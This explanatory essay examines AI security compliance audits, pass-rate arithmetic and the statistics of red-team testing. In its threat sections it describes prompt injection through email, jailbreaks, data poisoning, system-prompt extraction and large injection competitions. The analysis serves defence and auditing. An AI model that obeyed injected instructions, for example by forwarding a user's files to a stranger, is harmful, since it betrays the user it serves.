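# Security compliance audits of AI systems: what pass rates show and what audits leave out

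## What a security audit of an AI system examines

In a security audit, an auditor examines evidence against stated security criteria and reaches a conclusion. The basic unit of an audit is the control, a measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords or revoking a leaked password. Many of the companies that commission audits do so because a business partner's contract requires one, and they often summarize the outcome by saying that the system passed.

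A passed security audit can show different things about an AI system, depending on what the auditor examined. The auditor may have established that a control exists, meaning that the company has written it down and set it up. In a more thorough audit, the auditor establishes that the control works, meaning that staff and software carried it out when it was needed. Showing that it holds against someone trying to defeat it usually takes a different kind of evidence. For example, a company may have an excellent policy on leaked passwords that nobody follows. Even if everybody follows it, a thief may still copy the customer database in the hour before anyone notices the leak.

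### Who sets the criteria, who judges and who pays

One of the most common audits is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), in which an accounting firm reports on the controls of a company that provides a service to others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes broad criteria, and the audited company decides how to meet them. One example is *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), the report on ContractPodAI, which sells contract-management software that includes an AI contract analyst. One criterion in the report requires "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures" around protected information. ContractPodAI's managers chose password rules, account lockouts, logging and similar controls to meet it. The auditing firm, A-LIGN Assurance, wrote that it had limited its examination to the criteria and controls that management specified.

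Management also identifies the risks. If it overlooks one, there may be no control for the auditor to test. The auditor provides some check by judging whether the stated controls are enough to meet the criteria, but criteria this general leave a lot open to interpretation.

The evidence also comes from the company. Its staff used to send auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but now software often collects the records automatically from the company's systems. Only the accounting firm can issue the opinion, however. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that most vendors of this software are not accounting firms and so cannot attest that the controls are effective. Wisnieski (2026), in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*, also distinguishes gathering evidence from judging it.

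The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Accountants who spoke to the Journal of Accountancy described intense pressure on fees, and reports so alike that only the client's logo differed. These accountants have a stake in the complaint because their established firms compete with cheap, high-volume ones, but the incentive they describe is real. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* also warns that business arrangements with tool vendors can threaten auditors' independence, commonly through undue influence and self-interest. Accounting firms do undergo peer review, and according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews that cover SOC 2 work, starting in June 2026.

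Few outsiders see the full result of an audit. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 report is for the company itself and for parties who know the system well enough to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Everyone else sees a badge on a website. A SOC 2 examination ends in an opinion, so "passed" is imprecise. If a company advertises a pass rate, someone has counted controls or tests separately.

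### One control, from written policy to opinion

When a company runs a language model for paying customers, its engineers and servers hold keys, secret strings that decrypt files or prove that a program may use a service. Keys sometimes leak, perhaps because an engineer pastes one into public code, so the company needs a way to make an exposed key useless.

*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, includes a control requiring the company to be able to revoke and remove a key before its planned expiry when someone has compromised it or its holder has left the organisation. The guidelines are separate from SOC 2, but a company could write the same control into its SOC 2 description, and the control's ten audit steps roughly indicate what an examiner would want to see.

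The auditor first reads the policy to learn who may revoke a key, what triggers a revocation, who approves it, and when someone last reviewed the document. The policy might set a 24-hour deadline, for example, but reading it shows only that the control is documented.

The auditor next examines the control's design, checking whether it would work if everyone followed it as written. Under the Cloud Security Alliance steps, the company should remove a revoked key from model and configuration files, and the software that serves the model should either switch to a replacement or reject the old key. A policy that covered employees' passwords but not the keys inside the servers would fail this check.

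A Type 1 report assesses only the design of controls, on a single date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, runs its evaluations. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, to provide reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". A Type 1 auditor assumes that this condition holds and does not test it.

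A Type 2 report covers a period, so the auditor needs past cases. The company supplies a list of every key exposure in, say, the last twelve months, and the auditor must check that the list is complete, because an incident that nobody logged can't be in the sample. For a related control on secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare the company's inventory of models with its training logs and deployment records before they pick models to inspect. For key exposures, the auditor might compare incident tickets with the revocation log.

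Suppose the auditor selects five of the twelve exposures on the list. The auditor can test them in the four ways ContractPodAI's auditor described: asking staff what they did (inquiry), watching them do it (observation), reading the tickets and timestamps (inspection), or carrying out the procedure independently (re-performance), for instance by revoking a test key and then trying to use it. Inquiry is the weakest because the auditor is taking the client's word, and the accountants in the Journal of Accountancy worried that auditors rely on it too heavily in rushed examinations.

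If all five revocations met the deadline, the auditor writes "No exceptions noted", a phrase that appears throughout ContractPodAI's report. If one took nine days, the auditor records an exception. There may also be nothing to test. ContractPodAI requires staff to sign its employee handbook again whenever it changes, and the auditor found that it had not changed during the period. A key-revocation control could easily go untested too. In a year without a known leak, there are no revocations to sample, so the auditor learns nothing about how quickly staff would revoke a leaked key.

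The auditor then weighs the exceptions and forms an opinion. An unqualified opinion is favourable, and a qualified opinion is favourable except on stated points. More rarely, the auditor issues an adverse opinion, or a disclaimer when they cannot reach a conclusion. The accounting firm UHY points out that a company can receive an unqualified opinion despite exceptions, or despite controls that never came into use. An auditor who finds one late revocation in five might well still give an unqualified opinion if they think other safeguards made up for it.

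QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) records exceptions serious enough that the auditor qualified its opinion on four criteria. QuesTek sells a software platform for designing materials and had committed to fixing serious vulnerabilities within set deadlines. The auditor found that, over a three-month period, the company had missed the deadline for all 24 high-risk flaws in the sample from its vulnerability scans and for all three from its penetration test.

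Management's reply, on which the auditor expressed no opinion, is as informative as the finding. On the scan results, QuesTek conceded that a contractor had raised the flaws in monthly reviews and that its own staff had not submitted the change requests needed to fix them. It conceded less on the penetration test, writing that tickets often stay open for monitoring after the fix is in place, so some fixes recorded as late may have been made on time. It also proposed adding a clause to its deadlines for fixes that take more than three days. Because the company partly sets the standard it is audited against, it can remove an exception the next year either by working faster or by promising less. QuesTek's *2026 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2026) again includes management's responses to exceptions.

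None of these steps involves an attacker. If all five keys were revoked within 24 hours, that would be good evidence that the control works, but a thief could still have up to a day to use each key.

### Certificates, self-assessments and attack tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two standards that AI companies often cite alongside SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for managing AI. A certificate under either standard covers a management system, meaning the rules, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage that area. An auditor assessing our company against ISO/IEC 27001 would check whether it had recognised leaked keys as a risk, decided what to do about them, put someone in charge and corrected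 the arrangement when it failed. The auditor would look at some records, but the customer typically receives a short certificate with a statement of scope, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each test and its result.

A certification body conducts the audit and is itself overseen by an accreditation service. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes BSI as the first company that UKAS, the British accreditation service, accredited to certify organisations to that standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a separate standard for certifiers, which covers how they plan audits, how much time they allow, how they follow up after the first certificate, and when they suspend or withdraw it. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" on the certificate may be a single department of a larger one, so a buyer has to check that the certificate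 covers the department that makes the product.

In a self-assessment, the company answers the questions itself. It can use the same criteria as an outside auditor and answer candidly, and the process is a cheap way to find gaps. But no one independent is there to notice if the company leaves incidents off its list or interprets the policy generously.

Penetration testers attack the system. ContractPodAI has an outside firm do this every year. The testers look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, both from outside the network and from inside it, where they act as a disgruntled employee or an intruder who has already got in. A tester who found an old key in a configuration file would try it, which checks whether the key was revoked more directly than reading tickets does. Penetration tests also have limits, since the client specifies the method and the test covers only one moment. The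 SOC 2 auditor does not repeat the attack. At ContractPodAI, the auditor sampled the vulnerabilities from the penetration test and inspected the tickets to see whether staff had dealt with them.

An adversarial test applies the same idea to a model. Testers might try hundreds of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and report the share that succeed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such work and distinguishes a test from an audit. A test produces observations under particular conditions, while an audit judges whether the evidence is good enough to support a claim. The claim has to name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the threshold for success. For an attack, the conditions include a threat model, which is the set of assumptions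 about what the attacker knows and can do. The paper stresses that robustness under one kind of change is not evidence of robustness under every other kind. For example, a model that resists typed jailbreaks may comply with the same request hidden in an image.

What an audit can examine also depends on the auditor's access. Owotogbe and colleagues describe auditors who can only send queries and read the answers, auditors who can also inspect the model's internal parameters, and auditors who can see the code, data and internal test results behind the model. An auditor who can only send queries has little chance of finding out what was in the training data.

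### The company, the software and the model

In an audit report, "AI system" can mean several things. Auditors examine the company as an employer and an institution. ContractPodAI's auditor, for example, read background checks and signed confidentiality agreements, and watched an employee call the anonymous hotline for reporting misconduct. Auditors also examine the software around the model, including servers, user accounts, logs and backups. The model itself, the trained component that turns an input into an answer, may belong to another company.

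ContractPodAI's system description lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its software as providers of language-model services. The examination excludes Microsoft's cloud, which hosts the product, and the auditor assumes that Microsoft's own controls work. The auditor also assumes that customers check that the system's inputs and outputs are complete and correct. If someone plants text in a contract that causes the AI analyst to misread it, the customer is at least partly responsible for catching the mistake.

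Exclusions like these are normal, and companies disclose them. METR's report, for example, excludes its developers' sandboxes and all its non-production accounts. A customer who assumes that the audit covered everything is mistaken. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors check that an organisation using AI does not rely solely on its provider's audits. They look at how the organisation stores its own keys and configures the service, and whether it has tested its applications for prompt injection.

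Testing the model alone is not enough. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from the way components interact. Tricking a model that can only produce text might do little harm, but the same trick does much more damage if the model has access to a mailbox.

### The main threats

AI systems face some of the same security threats as other computer systems. An attacker who steals a password or key can log in and look like a legitimate user. An attacker who compromises a supplier can tamper with software that the target installs and trusts. In March 2026, this happened to users of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to AI models. LiteLLM's maker advertised SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. TechInformed reported that the malicious versions were built to steal credentials and were online for about 40 minutes.

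Some attacks depend on how models learn and respond. An attacker can poison training data with examples that teach the model a wrong or hidden behaviour. An attacker can also manipulate the inputs to a finished model, making small changes to an image or a text that cause the model to misread it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Model theft can mean copying the file that holds the model's parameters, or querying the model enough times to train an imitation on its answers.

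Key revocation helps against stolen credentials and copied files, but not against prompt injection, because that attacker needs no key. The attacker's instructions arrive in an ordinary email, which the assistant has permission to read for a user who has logged in properly. The model can then forward the user's files to a stranger even though every access control is working as designed.

Auditors can examine attacks on AI models if their criteria tell them to, but standards differ in how much of this they require. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for model providers explicitly cover prompt attacks, poisoning and model theft. Mostly, though, auditors following them verify that the company runs adversarial tests and acts on the findings, which is evidence that a control exists and works. One section also has auditors submit adversarial inputs to a sample of models themselves, to check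 whether the company's monitoring detects the inputs and raises an alarm. The monitoring can pass this check even if the model fails on every input.

### A sound certificate and an untested model

The gap is widest, by design, for a management-system certificate. The certification body ISO QSL (2026) says ISO/IEC 42001 "isn't a standard for AI tools"; it does not specify how to build a model or which algorithm to use. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* likewise describes the certificate in terms of structured process governance.

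Suppose two companies sell AI assistants, and each has identified prompt injection as a risk, tests for it every quarter, reports the results to management and keeps a plan for improvement. One attack in a hundred succeeds against the first company's assistant, compared with one in three against the second's. The second company's management has recorded the figure, accepted the risk for now and set a date for review. Both companies could conform to the standard, and the auditors who certified them would have done their work properly. A customer comparing the two certificates could not tell which assistant was safer to connect to a mailbox.

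The certificate still has some value. A company that has never set up such a process may not know its own figure, and it seems plausible that firms that measure a weakness are more likely to fix it. But that is a prediction about how managers will act, and it needs evidence from attacks and breaches. A company can also replace the model the week after an audit and keep its certificate if it follows its own procedure for changes, even if no one has tested how the new model responds to attacks.

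## How audit results become pass rates

Neither a SOC 2 opinion nor an ISO certificate contains a pass rate. If a company advertises that 98% of its controls passed, someone chose what to count. Other reasonable choices might have turned the same findings into 83% or a fail.

### Opinions, nonconformities and scores

An unqualified SOC 2 opinion can come with exceptions, so it is not a score of 100%. Such exceptions are quite common, according to Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?*. The audit firm Wolf & Company says an unqualified opinion suggests that the exceptions were not pervasive. If the problems are worse, their seriousness and spread determine whether the opinion is qualified or adverse, according to Schellman. No fixed number of exceptions separates these outcomes, so nobody can calculate a percentage from an opinion.

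Auditors who certify management systems record nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. For example, the certification body Brand Compliance classes it as major if a company has carried out no internal audits or management review. Under the ISO/IEC 17021-1 definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Major nonconformity*, several minor nonconformities can also amount to a major one if they concern the same requirement and together point to a systemic failure.

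Auditors need judgement to grade nonconformities, and the definition of a major one is contested. One view, in a contribution published by European Accreditation, is that an unmet requirement should count as major even if nobody can show that it affects the system's results. By that definition, some companies with only minor findings should have had major ones.

Automated checks typically give a pass or fail. Some assessors instead score each control on a scale, often from 0 to 5, and convert the total into a percentage. These percentages look like pass rates, but a company can score 60% without fully meeting any requirement.

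### Controls, tests and systems

The basic formula is simple:

pass rate = items that passed ÷ items counted

The items may be controls, tests or systems, and the choice can change the pass rate. In the key-revocation example, a company that revoked one key in five late passed 80% of the tests, but the control counts as a full pass if the auditor still judges that it works.

The pass rate can be much higher when auditors count controls than when they count systems. Suppose they check a company's 20 AI systems against the same 20 controls, and each system fails exactly one. The company has passed 380 of 400 control assessments, or 95%. But if a system has to pass every control, none of the 20 has passed, and the rate is 0%.

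A pass rate for systems also depends on which systems the company includes. Suppose a company runs 40 AI systems. Its inventory lists 25 of them, auditors have examined 20, and 18 have passed.

| Systems counted | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audited systems | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |
| Inventoried systems | 18 ÷ 25 | 72% |
| All systems | 18 ÷ 40 | 45% |

All three figures are correct. The 90% is the pass rate among audited systems, and the other two also reflect audit coverage. Auditors have audited 80% of the systems in the inventory, and the inventory lists 62.5% of the company's systems. Multiplying 90% by 80% gives 72%, the share of systems in the inventory that have passed an audit. Multiplying 72% by 62.5% gives 45%, the share of all the company's systems that have passed.

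The 45% is the share of all 40 systems known to have passed. The share that would pass if every system were audited could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 20 unaudited systems passed, to 95% (38 out of 40), if all of them did. The unaudited systems are probably worse than average, because nobody is likely to be looking after a system that isn't in the inventory, but the audit results can't confirm this.

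The company can easily raise the 90% by dropping the two failed systems from the audit's scope. It can then report 18 out of 18, while the share of all its systems known to have passed stays at 45%. If staff instead find five of the missing systems and add them to the inventory, the 72% falls to 60%, even though the company now knows more about its risks. A company that relies on its inventory cannot calculate the 45%, because it doesn't know about the 15 systems missing from it.

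### Controls marked "not applicable"

Companies can also reduce the number of controls counted by marking some as not applicable. Suppose a company has 100 controls, of which 80 pass, 10 fail and 10 are marked "N/A". Leaving out the N/A controls gives a pass rate of 80 out of 90, or 89%. Counting them as passes gives 90%, and counting them as failures gives 80%.

Leaving out "N/A" answers is often right. A company that trains no models, for example, has no training data to protect. But someone should check the reason, since a company that hasn't done the work may also answer "N/A". *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in answers to compliance questionnaires. On a question about fairness, the paper counts an unexplained "N/A" as a gap, but accepts the answer if the company explains that the system uses no demographic data. However, the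 published outline of the algorithm skips answers that are blank or marked "N/A" before looking for gaps, so if the software works exactly as outlined, it would miss the unexplained "N/A".

Some controls apply but never come into use, like ContractPodAI's rule about signing a changed handbook. Counting such a control as a pass would credit the company for something the auditor never saw working.

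### How a decisive failure disappears

A simple pass rate gives every control the same weight. The general formula allows for different weights and for partial credit:

weighted score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Each score runs from 0 for a fail to 1 for a full pass. If every weight is equal and every score is either 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary pass rate.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads staff email, and an auditor checks 50 controls. The company passes 49 of them, including background checks, backups and password rules. It fails the one that requires the assistant to resist prompt injection. If every control counts equally, the company scores 98%, although an attacker can take over the assistant by sending an email.

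If the failed control counts ten times as much as each of the others, the score drops to 83%. It would have to count more than 21 times as much to bring the score below 70%. A company that chooses its own weights has a reason to give less weight to its weak points. A veto is simpler, because a system that fails a control the auditor has designated as critical fails the audit, whatever its total score. Major nonconformities work somewhat like this, since a single one can delay certification.

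QuesTek Innovations' auditor qualified its opinion on four criteria because the company had fixed flaws late. SOC 2's security category has 33 criteria, so QuesTek could have advertised that it met 88% of them. By the auditor's count, though, it had fixed none of its 27 serious flaws on time, so a pass rate based on those flaws would have been 0%. The written opinion is more useful to a customer than either percentage because it describes the late fixes.

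Partial credit can hide failures in a similar way. A company that scores 3 out of 5 on each of 30 controls gets 60%, and so does one that scores 5 on 18 controls and has nothing in place for the other 12. The second company is probably much easier to attack.

### An automated assessor and two human ones

In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built an automated assessor for organisations that use language models and tested scoring of this kind. The assessor covers 30 controls in six areas, from governance to monitoring. For each control, a human operator types an answer and can upload documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then reads the material and proposes a score with reasons. The operator can accept or change the score.

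The scores run as follows:

- 0: no control exists
- 1: the organisation only claims to have one
- 2: partial or informal work
- 3: a formal, documented process that staff apply consistently
- 4: measurements tracked over time
- 5: automated monitoring and evidence of continuous improvement

The overall percentage is the total score divided by the maximum possible score, which is five points for each control that applies. With 30 applicable controls, the maximum is 150 points.

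An organisation scores well on this scale by providing good evidence about its process. For adversarial testing, it can earn a 4 by tracking how often prompt injections succeed, reviewing the results on schedule and linking them to fixes, even if the success rate is high. A 5 requires evidence that resistance is improving, but no minimum level of resistance.

Bhaladhare invented three organisations and wrote the documents each would submit. AskHR is a public chatbot at a company with patchy controls, seven of which have no evidence. HelpdeskAI is an internal assistant at a large company that has documents for everything, each with one deliberate gap. FinSight advises a bank's customers and has board-approved policies, outside attack testing and automated monitoring. The assessor gave them 23%, 33% and 71%. All three results fell within the ranges Bhaladhare had set in advance (below 30%,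 30–50% and above 60%).

Two people then scored the same 90 controls without seeing the model's scores. One was a graduate student who had done security audits in academic research, and the other worked in industry and had audited compliance there. They gave the same score on 65 controls, or 72.2%, and differed by more than one point on only two.

The thesis also reports average scores per control, which are easy to convert into percentages. The model's averages don't match its headline results:

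| System | Reported score | From the model's average | From the industry assessor's average | From the academic assessor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskHR | 23% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| HelpdeskAI | 33% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| FinSight | 71% | 81% | 77% | 79% |

FinSight's figures show one source of the confusion, because the results chapter and the appendix score its controls differently. The results chapter gives 29 controls a 4 and one a 5, which comes to 81%. The detailed log in the appendix gives four controls a 1 and one a 3, which lowers the total to 108 out of 150 points, or 72%. The three organisations rank the same in every version, and each version fits the ranges set in advance. But the method of calculating the headline score evidently changed the results by up to 11 percentage points, far more than the choice of human assessor did.

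Small differences between scores mean little when assessors disagree this often. A one-point disagreement on one control changes the total by about 0.7 percentage points. The two assessors disagreed on roughly eight controls per organisation. Their totals would have differed by five or six percentage points if the same assessor had always given the higher score, but most of the disagreements cancelled out and the totals were less than two percentage points apart. A customer comparing vendors scored at 71% and 75% by different assessors should not assume that the second is better. The gap between AskHR and FinSight is much too large for assessor disagreement to explain.

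Disagreement between assessors matters more if they also set a pass mark. On FinSight, the industry assessor gave six 3s, twenty-two 4s and two 5s, while the academic assessor gave eight 3s, sixteen 4s and six 5s. The academic's average was slightly higher, but if a control needs a 4 to pass, the academic's pass rate is lower, at 73% compared with 80%. The choice of pass mark also changes the model's result, which, calculated from FinSight's log, is 72% with partial credit but 87% if a 3 is a pass.

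The 72.2% agreement may be higher than strangers auditing real companies would reach. Both assessors knew Bhaladhare personally and could see the score range that Bhaladhare expected for each control. Real evidence is also messier than documents written for a test.

The thesis compares the two people's agreement rate of 72.2% with the model's rate of 81.1%, but the two rates define agreement differently. The two people agreed only if they gave the same score, while the model only had to come within half a point of their average. If one person gives a 3 and the other a 4, they disagree, but the model would count as agreeing with their average whether it gave a 3 or a 4. The figures therefore don't show that the model agrees with people better than people agree with one another.

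One disagreement particularly relevant to security was over AskHR's adversarial testing. The operator said that the company did this testing but uploaded no documents. The model gave this a 1, as the scale requires, and both people gave it a 3. Bhaladhare correctly concludes that the model is stricter than experienced assessors, but here the people also departed from the written rule. They may have been influenced by the expected range for that area of AskHR's controls, which was 2 to 3.

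Some scores had more to do with the handling of files than with security. The software initially couldn't read Word documents properly, which lowered three of AskHR's scores. Across the three organisations, the operator also failed to submit the right evidence for seven controls, although it existed. An earlier version of the software treated chatbots and financial advisers as having no vector store (a searchable database from which a model retrieves documents) and marked two controls as not applicable, although all three invented systems used a vector store. Bhaladhare caught this mistake before the main evaluation and added a question about vector stores.

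### A threshold for the EU AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide what evidence counts as a pass. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't give a number. A company that tests its system against 200 attacks and stops 180 of them cannot tell from the article whether 90% is enough.

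Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a way to set the number. They wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks for software to run before a company releases a new version of its system and while the system is in use. Nine of these concern robustness. The minimum share of attacks that a system must resist is:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor is a minimum for the field. The claimed level is the robustness that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, states in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is how far the system may fall short of that claim.

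Suppose a provider claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, the tolerated drop is 3 percentage points, and the floor is 90%. Subtracting the drop from the claim gives 92%, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 92%. If the provider had claimed 91%, the subtraction would give 88%, so the threshold would be the 90% floor.

The provider has a lot of influence over this result because its own claim sets the threshold. A more modest claim lowers the threshold, down to a floor of 90%. A provider that claims 99% must achieve 96%, while one that claims 93% needs only 90%. Providers have a reason to claim more, since customers may read the documentation too. But a provider could also lower its claim over time. If its system measures 92% and passes, it can put 92% in the next version of its documentation, and the new threshold will be 90%.

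The company also declares the tolerated drop. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark, or from an official European standard once one exists. Someone still has to pick the benchmark, and its attacks need to be about as hard as those in the company's own test. A 90% floor from an easy benchmark is a poor guide to what a system should achieve on a difficult one.

Paul and Nandy acknowledge that these choices rest on expert judgement. They propose recording each input and its source, so that an assessor can ask why a three-point drop is acceptable. This is better than a number that appears only in a script, but it helps only if the assessor has the knowledge and authority to object.

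The choice of attacks can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a system stops every attack in a set of old, well-known jailbreaks but only 84% of newer ones. With 100 attacks of each kind, it scores 92% and just passes. With 150 old attacks and 50 new ones, the same system scores 96%, and with 50 old and 150 new, it scores 88% and fails. Paul and Nandy include checks on the range of attacks and on reporting results for each type, which would expose the effect of the mix. They leave the selection of attacks to people who know the field.

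Their own case studies show how much a pass rate depends on which attacks are tested. In a system that writes marketing copy, the safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true. A company that tested only for overtly harmful outputs could report an excellent pass rate.

The other case was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. Of the 200 attacks Paul and Nandy tried, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. They report that both figures "exceeded" the threshold. But the threshold is a minimum for attacks resisted, so the figures to compare with it are 77% and 92%. Paul and Nandy don't give the claim, drop or floor they used. With the numbers in the example above, the chatbot would fail on protecting its instructions and barely pass on prohibited advice, even though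 8% of attacks obtained it.

Across the two systems, the software found all 12 problems that experts had found by hand. On the chatbot, this took 18 hours of work instead of 72. Paul and Nandy also report that the software covers 43 out of 43 of the Act's requirements, but they wrote those 43 checks themselves. They warn that passing certifies only the criteria encoded in the software and is no substitute for legal judgement.

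### When Article 15 applies

Paul and Nandy expected the rules for high-risk systems to take effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed those rules. The sections that contain Article 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I has until August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

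In early December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, but other parts of the Act apply. The bans on certain uses of AI are in force, as are separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. For models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, these duties include adequate cybersecurity, though the Act again sets no number. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

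Paul and Nandy counted three violations in their case studies as serious enough to trigger penalties. One, the missing marks on the marketing copy, would break a rule now in force. The other two, a lack of human oversight and of continuous risk management, concern duties that the chatbot's provider will not have until December 2027.

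## What a pass rate can prove

Suppose a company has decided what to count and honestly reports that its AI system passed every test. How much we can infer about future failures depends on how many tests it ran and on assumptions that attackers have good reason to violate.

### A perfect record

In the most favourable case, each test is an independent random draw from the situations the system will meet. If the system fails in a share p of those situations, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a perfect record a remarkable fluke. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% fluke, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p:

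upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 100 passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 1,000 it is about 0.3%, though a single failure in those 1,000 tests would raise it to about 0.47%. The results are consistent with any failure rate from zero up to the bound. The 95% confidence means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what was known about the system before testing.

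Audit samples are often much smaller than this. If an auditor checks five key revocations and finds all five on time, as many as 45% of the company's revocations could still be late in the long run. A pass rate for controls, such as 49 out of 50, gives no such bound, because background checks and backups are not a random sample of the things an attacker might do.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test with no failures is good evidence that a model has no common failures, but poor evidence that it has no rare ones. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor. One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%.

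Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should move someone undecided between two failure rates, one half the other. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean answers shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A result with one harmful answer would still favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

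How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator needs 915 clean tests if the higher of the two rates is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

### A persistent attacker

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

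1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that passed all of its 1,000 tests could still be this vulnerable.

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 tests would produce no failures only 5% of the time. If the system fails at that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With the failure rate at the bound for n clean tests, an attacker who makes k tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of tries to clean tests.

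| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Attacker's chance at that rate, 100 tries | Attacker's chance at that rate, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

To keep this worst case at 5%, a company needs about 58 clean tests for every try the attacker can make. For an attacker who can try 1,000 times, that is about 58,000 clean tests.

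These are worst cases, and the clean record doesn't show that the system is this weak. If the true failure rate were 0.001%, the same 1,000 tries would have only a 1% chance of producing even one failure. An auditor can't tell from the clean record which of the two situations is the real one.

Attackers can realistically make a large number of attempts, because they can automate them and recruit help. Dziemian (2026), of the security firm Gray Swan, describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. Each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, and every model failed at least once.

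The company can partly limit k, the number of tries an attacker gets. If it blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, an attacker with one account and a 0.3% chance per try succeeds about 3% of the time. Account lockouts and monitoring, which auditors already examine, are therefore useful even against attacks on the model. They help less if the attacker can open new accounts or only needs to compromise any one of the company's thousand customers.

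### Tests and attacks that resemble one another

Both formulas assume that the tests are independent. Testers often produce many variants from a limited number of templates, and a model that resists one variant will probably resist the others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the number of tests in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand tests then count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate, but correlation of this kind always makes a record with no failures more likely.

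A pass rate also depends on what is counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were judged more harmful. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

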